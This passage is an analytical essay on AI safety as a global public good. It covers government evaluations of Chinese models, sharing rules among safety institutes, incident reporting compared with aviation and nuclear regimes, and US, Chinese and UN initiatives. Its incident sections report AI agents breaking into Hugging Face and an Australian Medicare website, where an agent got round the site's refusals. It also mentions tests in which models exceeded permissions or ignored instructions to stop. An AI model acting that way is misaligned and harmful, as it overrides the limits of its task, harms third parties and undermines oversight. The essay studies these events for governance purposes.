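Other objections concerned the method. The centre used item response theory instead of averaging the test scores. This technique, which comes from school examinations, estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and fails. DeepSeek scored about 800 points, against 999 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. If a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, as it usually does on such a scale, Opus had about three times DeepSeek's odds and GPT-5.5 about fourteen times.

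These scores come from *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), an article on the small Russian site takoekino.pro that also collected the critics' complaints. Two of the nine tests were private, so outsiders could not reproduce the result, and the gap was widest on those two. GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent and DeepSeek about 32 on one private cybersecurity test, while Opus scored 91 and DeepSeek 90 on a public science test. One pseudonymous developer denied that any gap existed.

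That denial goes too far, because DeepSeek also trailed on some public tests. It solved 74 per cent of the problems in a public set of software repairs, against 81 per cent for GPT-5.5. But the complaint about hidden tests is serious. If DeepSeek had learned the public questions during training, it would do worse on hidden ones, and the centre would be right to rely on them. It would also do worse if the centre had chosen hidden tests that happened to suit American models. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because hiding the questions keeps a test valid but also stops them from checking it.

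A second institute can help. The British institute's evaluation, which included DeepSeek V4 Pro, found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This doesn't directly contradict the American result, since the British evaluation covered only cyberattacks and compared open models with closed ones. But a government that had read only the American evaluation would have had a simpler picture.

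The two institutes then jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and NIST published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026. One test measured how far a model got in turning each of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into a working attack. Kimi averaged 32.2 per cent, against 76.2 for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished one attempt in ten. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with either task.

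Because Kimi's weights are public, an outside laboratory with enough computing power could check how the model performs. The American models' results are harder to reproduce because the institutes switched off those models' safeguards for the test and, as Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, did not name them. The warning about Kimi is still useful everywhere, since attackers in any country can download the model.

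### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The members promised to share research findings, results of their own evaluations, ways of interpreting tests and technical tools "as appropriate", which left each free to decide what to share.

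For their first joint exercise, the members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that all of them could obtain. In July 2025 they reported on a joint test of AI agents that covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information, and cybersecurity. Exercises like these show whether institutes get the same result from the same test. They also let smaller institutes practice and try tests in their own languages.

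By February 2026 the members had renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and published points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations. The new name puts measurement first and, like the American centre's, leaves out "safety". Members can agree on measurement more easily because they can settle how to run a test without deciding which results should stop a release, but the change may make the network less useful as a source of warnings.

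In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) calls the network one of the most tangible results of the international AI summits. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants to link it to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI so that more countries have a say in what the institutes measure. That would give those countries more influence over the tests, but not access to unreleased models.

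### What should the two institutes share?

The phrase "as appropriate" leaves open the difficult decisions about what to share. Shortly after the network began, Thurnherr (2025) proposed that the British and American institutes sort any information that seemed useful to share into three tiers, based on whether it included a company's proprietary information and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security.

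| Tier | What belongs there |
| --- | --- |
| Share by default | Standards for evaluations and risk management, test software such as Inspect, lessons on running an institute, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research results, risk estimates and forecasts, detailed test methods, evaluation results once a model is out |
| Withhold from the network for now | Access to unreleased models, results from before release, proprietary details of models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

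Thurnherr argues for sharing on the grounds that it serves the two institutes' own interests. If other countries adopt similar tests, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to wherever the rules are weakest. More capable partners can also take on some of the work.

An institute may withhold its testing methods and results because companies may stop cooperating if it passes on their secrets. Leaks are also a danger, since a criminal could use the methods to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and the results could point a rival state towards promising research.

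The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each institute independently had a 2 per cent chance per year of leaking what it receives (an invented figure), sharing with ten would carry about an 18 per cent chance of at least one leak per year. Thurnherr would therefore allow the two institutes to share some sensitive information with particular trusted allies, but not with the whole network.

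Most of the first tier is information that an institute could publish, and Inspect is already free to everyone. The network therefore adds most in the middle tier, where members might see detailed methods that are too risky to publish. Thurnherr is least definite about this tier and suggests dividing its categories more finely, since results on one subject can be much more sensitive than results on another. The British institute has shared some results beyond the network, publishing its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra after the model was released.

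Thurnherr gives another reason to avoid sharing too much. If every institute uses the same methods, they may all miss the same danger, and a strategy that many institutes have adopted is harder to correct. The dispute over DeepSeek supports keeping some duplication.

The tiers could change if a law let the institutes compel companies to share information. The institutes would then have less reason to keep secrets for fear of losing companies' cooperation, but the law would not reduce the danger of leaks.

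### Who can use what

Software, published methods and findings already work as public goods. Findings may matter most to small states, because their officials can act on a warning even if they cannot run the test themselves. Findings remain public goods only while the institutes keep publishing, and the American centre's record since mid-2026 shows that publication can stop quickly.

Hidden tests, unpublished results and early access work as club goods. Developers and the American government, not the institutes, decide who gets early access to the newest models. Britain spends roughly $80 million a year on its institute but still lost some of its access for a time.

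A leading state can't supply staff and computing power to everyone, because people who are training one country's testers can't train another's at the same time. It could instead run tests for other countries. The Zero Energy network is already built and another run costs a few hundred dollars, so testing a new model for twenty governments costs hardly more than testing it for one. Adapting the network to resemble a particular country's hospitals or banks would take more skilled work, but far less than setting up an institute there. The country would still have to trust the results unless it had enough staff to repeat some of the tests.

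## Can leading AI states supply incident information to everyone?

Evaluations show what an AI system does under test, while incident information shows what AI systems have done in use or in tests that went wrong. Its holders would often rather hide it. A laboratory gains credit for publishing a good safety method, but publishing an account of its own failure may lead to a lawsuit.

In aviation, a warning that reaches only one airline can leave others to repeat the same mistake. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

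### What a useful report contains

On 10 September 2026 OpenAI emailed the Australian government to report that one of its AI agents had broken into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The email, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, described the site's security weakness in general terms and listed what the agent had read. OpenAI said it had found no sign of access to patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

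This is much of what a victim needs to fix the vulnerability and check for damage. Other governments and developers need to know what the developer had asked the agent to do, which safeguards were missing, why the agent went beyond its task, how long the developer took to notice, and whether the same model has done similar things elsewhere. Even Australia lacked some of this information at first. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, the minister responsible said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing twelve days after the email.

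Australian officials classed the breach as "low impact", which was reasonable for the data, since most of it was already public or harmless. For anyone studying AI agents, it was more important that the site had refused the agent's requests and the agent found a way round. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. A reporting system that ranks incidents only by damage would put this one near the bottom, along with United's near miss.

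Reports are also easier to compare if they answer the same questions. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, narrowed 88 possible criteria for describing an incident to 29. Seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident, but only in the sense that a complete report has to include them. Governments don't have to use the framework, and China is not an OECD member.

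The OECD also runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from news coverage. It doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation, but it misses incidents that journalists haven't heard about. The Medicare breach, for example, did not become public until 97 days after it happened.

### Why holders stay silent

An incident report can become evidence against whoever files it. Australia's inquiry is considering whether OpenAI committed a crime, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that Australian law prohibits computer intrusion. The government would probably not have known of the breach without OpenAI's email, since its own agencies had missed it.

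Concern for their reputation can discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which it began after a more serious break-in in July. A developer that did no such review would have had nothing to disclose and would have looked safer. Explaining an incident fully may also reveal how a company trains its models or what it has not yet released. The Medicare agent, for example, was an internal agent without the usual safeguards.

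Temporary secrecy is sometimes justified. The Medicare site stayed online until 15 September, so publishing the weakness on the 10th would have alerted criminals while they could still exploit it. Security researchers usually tell the owner first and the public after the repair. Governments also worry that disclosing an incident may show a rival which systems their AI can break into, or which of their own systems are easy to attack.

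As an invented example, suppose a company would lose 10 through legal trouble and reduced trust if it reported an incident, and 30 if it hid the incident and the truth came out. If the truth has a chance *p* of coming out, hiding the incident means an average loss of 30*p*, so a company that considers only its own losses reports when *p* is above one third. Other companies and countries might gain 50 from the report, but their gain does not affect the decision.

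A government can encourage reporting by punishing concealment more heavily or by protecting those who report. If concealment cost 100 instead of 30, the company would report whenever *p* was above 10 per cent. If concealment still cost 30 but protection cut the cost of reporting from 10 to 2, the company would report whenever *p* was above about 7 per cent. American aviation relies heavily on protection.

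Governments that receive reports can also prefer to keep incidents quiet. Emails tabled in the Australian parliament show that ministerial staff worried OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready. The security chief of Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, wrote that he would seek the company's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

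After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, wanted pilots to report their mistakes. Pilots had little reason to report them to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, has collected the reports since 1976.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report almost any safety problem to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove the names, warn those who can fix a hazard, and put many of the reports in a public database. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days will normally escape a fine or suspension, provided that it was not deliberate and the pilot has no recent record of other violations.

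Reporting is voluntary, so the fair test is whether people report. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It also warns that the reports cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people don't report.

Accidents and serious incidents fall under a separate, compulsory system. An annex to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires the country where the event occurred to notify the other countries concerned, such as those that registered or built the aircraft. An investigation follows, with a final report within a year if possible. States do this unevenly, and the airlines' trade association has complained that a large minority of recent accident investigations produced no published final report.

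An AI version of NASA's system would suit employees who notice something wrong inside a company, but it would work less well for the companies themselves. So few companies build the most capable systems that removing the name from a report would often not hide its source. Forgiving a company is also harder to defend when its AI agent has broken into somebody else's computers, and even in aviation the protection does not cover accidents.

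### Early notification of nuclear accidents

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station found radioactive contamination from outside their plant, and Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was in force by October.

The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could affect safety in another country. The state responsible must immediately notify the countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency, giving the nature, time and exact place of the accident. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the amount released, the weather and the protective measures it plans, and update this information as the situation changes. Each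 member must also name a contact point.

The convention has no inspections or penalties, and the state that had the accident judges whether the release is serious enough to report. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan sent information to the agency, but the agency's head pressed for more, and South Korea complained that it had no advance notice when Japan released contaminated water into the sea. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied a release and no state has reported one. Levels in most of Europe were too low to harm anyone, so a government could have argued that it had nothing to report. The cases are few, but they suggest that states comply reasonably well when an accident is obvious and badly when they can deny it.

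*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. Aviation and nuclear power differ on several of the dimensions it uses.

| | NASA's aviation system | 1986 nuclear convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Individual aviation workers | Governments |
| Who receives the report | NASA, then the public without names | Countries that may be affected, and the atomic energy agency |
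| What it covers | Almost any safety problem, including near misses | Releases that could matter in another country |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Binding, with no penalty |
| Main reason to report | Protection from punishment | Neighbours may detect the accident anyway |

The last row poses a problem for AI. A government that hides a reactor accident faces a high *p*, because radiation drifts across borders and instruments detect it. An AI agent's break-in can look like ordinary internet traffic, and Australia's security agencies did not notice one on a government website. A treaty on AI incidents copied from the nuclear convention would lack the independent detection that makes hiding a nuclear accident risky.

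### Two incidents in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two American non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, published reports of their own. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

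Anyone in any country could therefore read three accounts, two of them by outsiders, about six weeks after the event. That is fairly good, though the delay was long for other companies running similar tests. The victim also went public first, which left OpenAI little to gain from silence.

In the Medicare case the victim knew nothing, and the disclosure was much slower. The dates come mainly from the documents the Australian government tabled in parliament in November.

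| Stage | Time taken |
| --- | --- |
| From the breach on 19 June until OpenAI had recorded it internally, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the agency took the site offline on 15 September | 5 days |
| From then until Albanese announced the breach on 24 September | 9 days |

OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro. Some checking was necessary, because a false alarm wastes the recipient's time, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later, as the nuclear convention requires. It also sent the email to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later.

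The information then moved slowly inside the government. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which had the most obvious interest in an out-of-control AI agent, learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. A minister's adviser had to ask whether anyone had told the institute, and the agency's security chief replied that nobody had. Other governments had to wait for the news. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

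In September OpenAI also introduced a framework for disclosing such incidents and described six others. According to an email from the Australian minister's office, which cited news coverage, the deadline is six business days for incidents ready for disclosure and twelve for those needing a minor investigation. OpenAI still decides when an incident is ready for disclosure.

### What the law requires

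The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show compliance, gives them two days to file a first report if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

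Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will allow 72 hours.

A delay of 29 days would exceed all these limits, but the Californian law might not have covered the Medicare breach, because its definition of a critical incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. A bigger problem is that neither law obliges the officials who receive reports in Brussels or Sacramento to warn countries outside their territory. California's office can pass reports to other state and federal officials and is to publish anonymised yearly summaries. The summaries would help researchers everywhere but come much too late for a government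 with a vulnerable website.

### The American-Chinese channel

When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which differ slightly on when the next exchange would take place. The White House said "by" November, while the Chinese State Council said "in" November.

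Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to share practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert.

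Those details matter because earlier hotlines between the two countries have failed when relations were bad. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that calls went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. One existing military line needs 48 hours' notice for a call, which is far too slow for a spreading computer attack. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum modelled partly on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. They think such forums last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

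It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, following a first round in September under Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Neither government seems to have announced since that it happened. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination on its safety risks. That meeting covered many subjects and does not settle whether officials have agreed how the channel will work.

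A working notification channel between the United States and China would be a club good with two members. It could still protect everyone if it stopped one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But it would not have helped Australia, because the agreement, as published, provides only for the two leading states to notify each other. The nuclear convention, by contrast, requires a state to notify the countries that may be harmed.

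### The part of the record that the leaders lack

Even if both leading states made their developers report every incident promptly to all countries, the record would have large gaps, because a developer can see what its system did but often not what followed. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write messages and then defrauds pensioners in Kenya, the developer may have a record of the conversation, while the bank and the police know about the theft. Developers of open-weight models usually don't even have the conversation, since users run those models on their own computers.

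Reports from the countries where people use AI therefore have to supplement those from leading states. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes a system that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. This combination would also suit an international system, because developers, victims and members of the public tend to notice different things.

A second set of reports would also make it possible to estimate roughly how many incidents both sets miss. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, the countries where the harm occurred report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The developers' list contains 12 of the other list's 30, or 40 per cent. If the lists are independent, the developers have probably reported about 40 per cent of all incidents, so the total is near 100. The two lists together contain 58 incidents, so about 42 went unreported. The true total is probably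 higher, because a dramatic incident is more likely than a minor one to appear on both lists.

A leading state could pay for a shared database and for staff to check reports, remove names and translate them. This would cost far less than building frontier models. Other governments might hesitate to send embarrassing reports to a state whose companies caused the incidents, so a body with no enforcement powers and several funders would probably receive more reports, as NASA does in aviation.

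Contributors would also want something in return. Giving access only to countries that contribute would discourage free-riding, but it would shut out governments with too few specialists to detect incidents. Warnings and summaries could go to everyone, while sensitive details could go only to countries that submit their own reports.

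## Who supplies these goods now?

Other countries can rely on free AI safety tests and honest incident reports only while some state keeps supplying them. Joseph Nye uses the term "Kindleberger trap" for a change of power in which the old leader stops supplying global public goods and the new one does not start.

### Nye's two traps

Nye (2017) described the Kindleberger trap in a warning to Donald Trump about China, days before Trump first took office. In the "Thucydides trap", named after the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, an established power becomes so afraid of a rising one that war breaks out. The Kindleberger trap is the opposite danger, that China "seems too weak rather than too strong" and does too little to provide global public goods.

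Nye's example was the United States of the 1930s, which had overtaken Britain but did not provide what Britain had provided. Nye (2021) blames the lack of American leadership for genocide and world war as well as for the Depression. This claim is much broader than Kindleberger's, which concerned the depth and length of the Depression. In Nye's account, the turning point was Harry Truman's postwar decision to enter permanent alliances and keep troops abroad.

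Nye worried about China, the rising power. Two months later, Chen (2017), in *China's Global Governance Challenge and Domestic Reforms*, replied that the problem was the United States, which still had the means to lead but was refusing the responsibility, while China was eager to do more but lacked the capability. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *The 'reverse Kindleberger Trap'* likewise sees the United States as the problem in the next financial crisis. According to Brookings' *Global economic governance* (2026), China is both unable and unwilling to lead.

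A state that lacks the means to supply these goods needs time or partners. If the problem is a lack of will, one election can change the state's position, and another can change it back, so other countries can't rely on it when they plan.

*The US, China and the Kindleberger Trap* (Buti and Bertoldi, 2026) argues that neither superpower is ready to bear the cost of global public goods, but that a broad group of countries could supply them instead. The candidate suppliers of AI safety are therefore the United States, China and groups of other states. Each would need to be able and willing to supply it, and open, meaning that countries outside its circle of friends could benefit too.

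The Kindleberger trap fits AI safety imperfectly, because no state had been supplying AI safety for long. Britain founded its AI testing institute in 2023 and the United States founded one in 2024, whereas Britain had been stabilising the world economy for decades before 1914.

### The United States

The United States is the state most able to supply these goods, since its companies build most of the leading models. It also has relevant experience. In *Assuring Intelligence*, Nguyen points out that the country built the systems that let people trust aircraft, banks and medicines, and asks whether it will do the same for AI before the opportunity passes.

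The United States has been less willing to supply these goods since 2025. Werbach (2025) argues in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the Biden administration treated AI as a race that the United States could lead without necessarily winning, so it restricted China's access to chips while promoting safety at home. The Trump administration believes that the race has a winner, and subtitled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Werbach says that it undid American work on AI governance and attacked other countries and international organisations that wanted to coordinate. In February 2026, the United States cast one of the two votes against the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI, whom the General Assembly approved with 117 votes in favour.

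Werbach reports that the administration narrowed the safety institutes' work to cybersecurity and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend), two areas where a catastrophe could damage national security. Dropping work on bias and privacy therefore removed little of the global public good, which is mainly protection from catastrophes that cross borders.

The administration's main AI project abroad is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and energy, along with advanced manufacturing. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a joint declaration in San Francisco with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the State Department's statement, which lists five proposed working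 groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbours and security hubs for supply chains
- the security and resilience of "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI

The signatories agreed to protect both critical infrastructure, such as ports, power and communications, and sensitive technology. They define sensitive technology as technology that would give "hostile actors" a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, if they stole or otherwise acquired it. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* describes preventing leaks of technical knowledge as a central aim.

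Pax Silica is therefore a club good by design, since it exists partly to keep things from outsiders. Outsiders still get some of the benefit, because a steadier supply of chips helps buyers everywhere. None of the five groups has AI testing or incident reporting as its stated subject, although the fifth could take them on. It would be well placed to do so, because six of the ten signatories were also founding members of the international network of testing institutes.

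It is unclear how much the United States will spend on the project. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published by Bureaucracy Times, a little-known American site, mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. It also questions how the government will finance and monitor them. The Panama project alone would cost five times the yearly budget of the American centre that tests AI models.

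The declaration does not name China, but the Commerce Department published a related rule on the same day. The rule is meant to stop companies headquartered in China from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to Tseng (2026) in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. A day later, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to exclusive groupings.

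The United States gives some safety goods to everyone. Its assessment of Kimi K3, made jointly with Britain, is free to read, and so are some of its other test results. But it decides case by case what to publish and which allies see models early. Britain, for example, lost its access in September. Countries outside those alliances have no arrangement for early access.

### China

China's main project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), the organisation is independent of other bodies, is guided by the purposes of the UN Charter, and aims to steer AI development in a "beneficial, safe, and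 equitable direction".

The World AI Cooperation Organization has grown since then. The Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members in November, when China ratified the agreement, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement with effect from 26 November, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru. Members have held a first meeting in Beijing. They include Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia and Serbia, but as of October no member of the G7 or the European Union had joined, according to *Waico* in The Business Times.

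In October, China asked the European Commission to join WAICO, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az, which was relaying a Brussels outlet. In November, China's ambassador in Washington publicly invited the United States, as UA.News reported in *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. On paper, WAICO is more open than Pax Silica.

Xi Jinping announced China's own contributions the day after the signing. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) and the Chinese business publication Caixin Global describe most of them.

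| What China offers | What other countries get | Does it help with AI safety? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 training places over five years | Skills for people from developing countries | It could, if the courses teach testing or regulation |
| "Mazu", an AI weather-warning system, for 30 countries | Earlier warning of dangerous weather | No, it protects people from the weather |
| Centres with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN | Help with using AI | Indirectly at most |
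| Open-weight models | Models that anyone can download and adapt | Both ways: outsiders can test them, but users can strip out the safeguards |
| WAICO | Joint projects, shared strategies and standards | Partly, since standards and governance are among its tasks |

Most of this concerns access and development. That is a reasonable offer, and many developing countries want it more than help with catastrophic risk. At the Beijing meeting, Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics but also asked for affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

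The 1,000 training places a year could matter for safety. If a hundred countries shared them equally, each would have fifty trained people after five years. That would be enough to staff a small evaluation office if all fifty learned to test AI systems and then stayed in government, but the courses may be about something else.

*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, presents three experts' assessments of WAICO. One of them, Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the institute, thinks WAICO treats safety and governance as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. She adds that little is known about its funding, and so far it looks to her mostly like a grouping of projects that China was already running with individual countries. This broad meaning of safety makes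 it hard to tell how much protection from AI risks China is supplying.

China does produce safety goods in the narrower sense, mostly outside these offers. The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 cites several. In September a national committee issued the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, with a section on managing the risks of AI agents. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance published a set of tests, ForesightSafety Bench, in which some models exceeded their permissions or ignored human instructions to stop. Researchers anywhere can read the framework and the test results, so these are public goods. The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference called for early warning, emergency response and international crisis-management mechanisms but did not commit China to paying for them.

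Open-weight models are the most public good that either leading state supplies, since nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. Caixin Global reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, praised China for them and called open source essential for accessibility. Practical access is narrower. Kimi K3, released during the Shanghai conference, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, far more memory than any single AI chip has. A ministry in a poor country would probably have to rent the computers to run it.

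Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it brought stricter testing to the Chinese models that its members use.

China may not be able to keep supplying these models. In the same collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that companies can't charge much for a model that anyone may run, and that fierce competition among Chinese developers reduces their profits further. If she is right, these developers may eventually lack the money to stay near the frontier. The supply depends on their commercial decisions and on Chinese policy, much as British testers' access depends on American companies and the White House.

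### Groups of other states

The United Nations is the most open of the three candidates. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first dialogue in Geneva. Any government can use the report without joining a club or siding with Washington or Beijing.

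The panel runs no laboratory and has no power to make a company hand over a model, so it assesses and summarises evidence that others have produced. Other UN work tends to focus on access to AI, as China's does. Caixin Global reports that more than 20 countries have joined a UN network for building AI capacity, and that the UN planned to propose a fund for AI development. Guterres also called for mutually recognised standards for testing models.

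Britain, Singapore and the European Union each supply more specialised goods. Britain tests models and publishes many of the results, including a December 2025 report that drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems. Singapore has run a testing sandbox for generative AI since 2023 and also convenes scientists to discuss research priorities. Werbach regards evaluation as central to both countries' AI strategies.

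The EU supplies rules. Its AI Act gives the EU's AI Office the legal power to request access to a model to evaluate it, whereas Britain's institute relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. Other countries may gain from European rules without adopting them, because a company that makes its model safer for Europe may find it simplest to sell the same version everywhere. But it doesn't have to, and it could also keep its newest model out of Europe.

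Such states could afford to do more together. Ten countries could match the budget of Britain's institute for about $8 million a year each, and they would make a plausible k-group. But they lack the leading models. The United States and China have roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and a jointly owned institute would still depend on American companies for access to the newest closed systems.

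Buti and Bertoldi hope that Europe will build coalitions of middle powers, and the Brookings commentary calls such states a possible "third pole" that could keep rules-based cooperation going when the great powers will not. Both discuss mainly the world economy. The idea applies to AI only to the extent that middle powers have something to bargain with, and the clearest example is the EU's large market. Middle powers also have limited independence, since Britain and Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration and the EU has joined Pax Silica.

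### What the November assessment measured

The November 2026 assessment for the World Internet Conference was an attempt to score public goods provision directly. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. For each of 24 countries, the team looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions and used the answers to place the country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. One indicator covers training, shared knowledge and public goods.

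| Tier | What a country needs for the public goods indicator |
| --- | --- |
| S | Everything in tier A, with evidence of continued updates |
| A | Safety or governance training at home, programmes for other countries, published guidance, and tools that others can use |
| B | Training at home, with guidance, tools or updates |
| C | Training at home, guidance or tools |
| D | None of these |

Only tiers S and A require a country to help others build capacity. The scale records only whether something exists, so a government that ran one seminar for foreign officials would meet the requirement to help others as well as one that trained thousands. A country that trained many foreign officials but none of its own could rank no higher than tier C.

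The researchers count tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". In the part of the assessment on international cooperation and capacity building, the countries in those tiers were:

| Indicator | Countries out of 24 |
| --- | --- |
| Taking part in international bodies, standards and shared evaluation methods | 14 |
| Training, shared knowledge and public goods | 9 |
| Public consultation and communication about risk | 9 |
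| Cross-border warnings, shared cases and joint exercises | 7 |

Four indicators across 24 countries give 96 judgements, of which 41 per cent, or 39, fell in the top two tiers. The other three indicators account for 14, 9 and 7 of those 39, which leaves nine for public goods.

About three-eighths of these countries have a serious programme for sharing safety and governance resources, and half as many countries exchange warnings and hold exercises as attend international bodies. Joining a body is easy, but exchanging warnings takes permanent staff and sometimes requires governments to admit embarrassing things.

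The assessment gives no country totals or rankings, so it does not show whether the United States or China supplies more. The sample also favours rich countries, which make up 13 of the 24. It includes nine of the ten signatories of the San Francisco declaration but omits Russia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan, all members of WAICO. The evidence runs to 31 August 2026 and excludes anything governments keep secret.

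### Two hegemons at once

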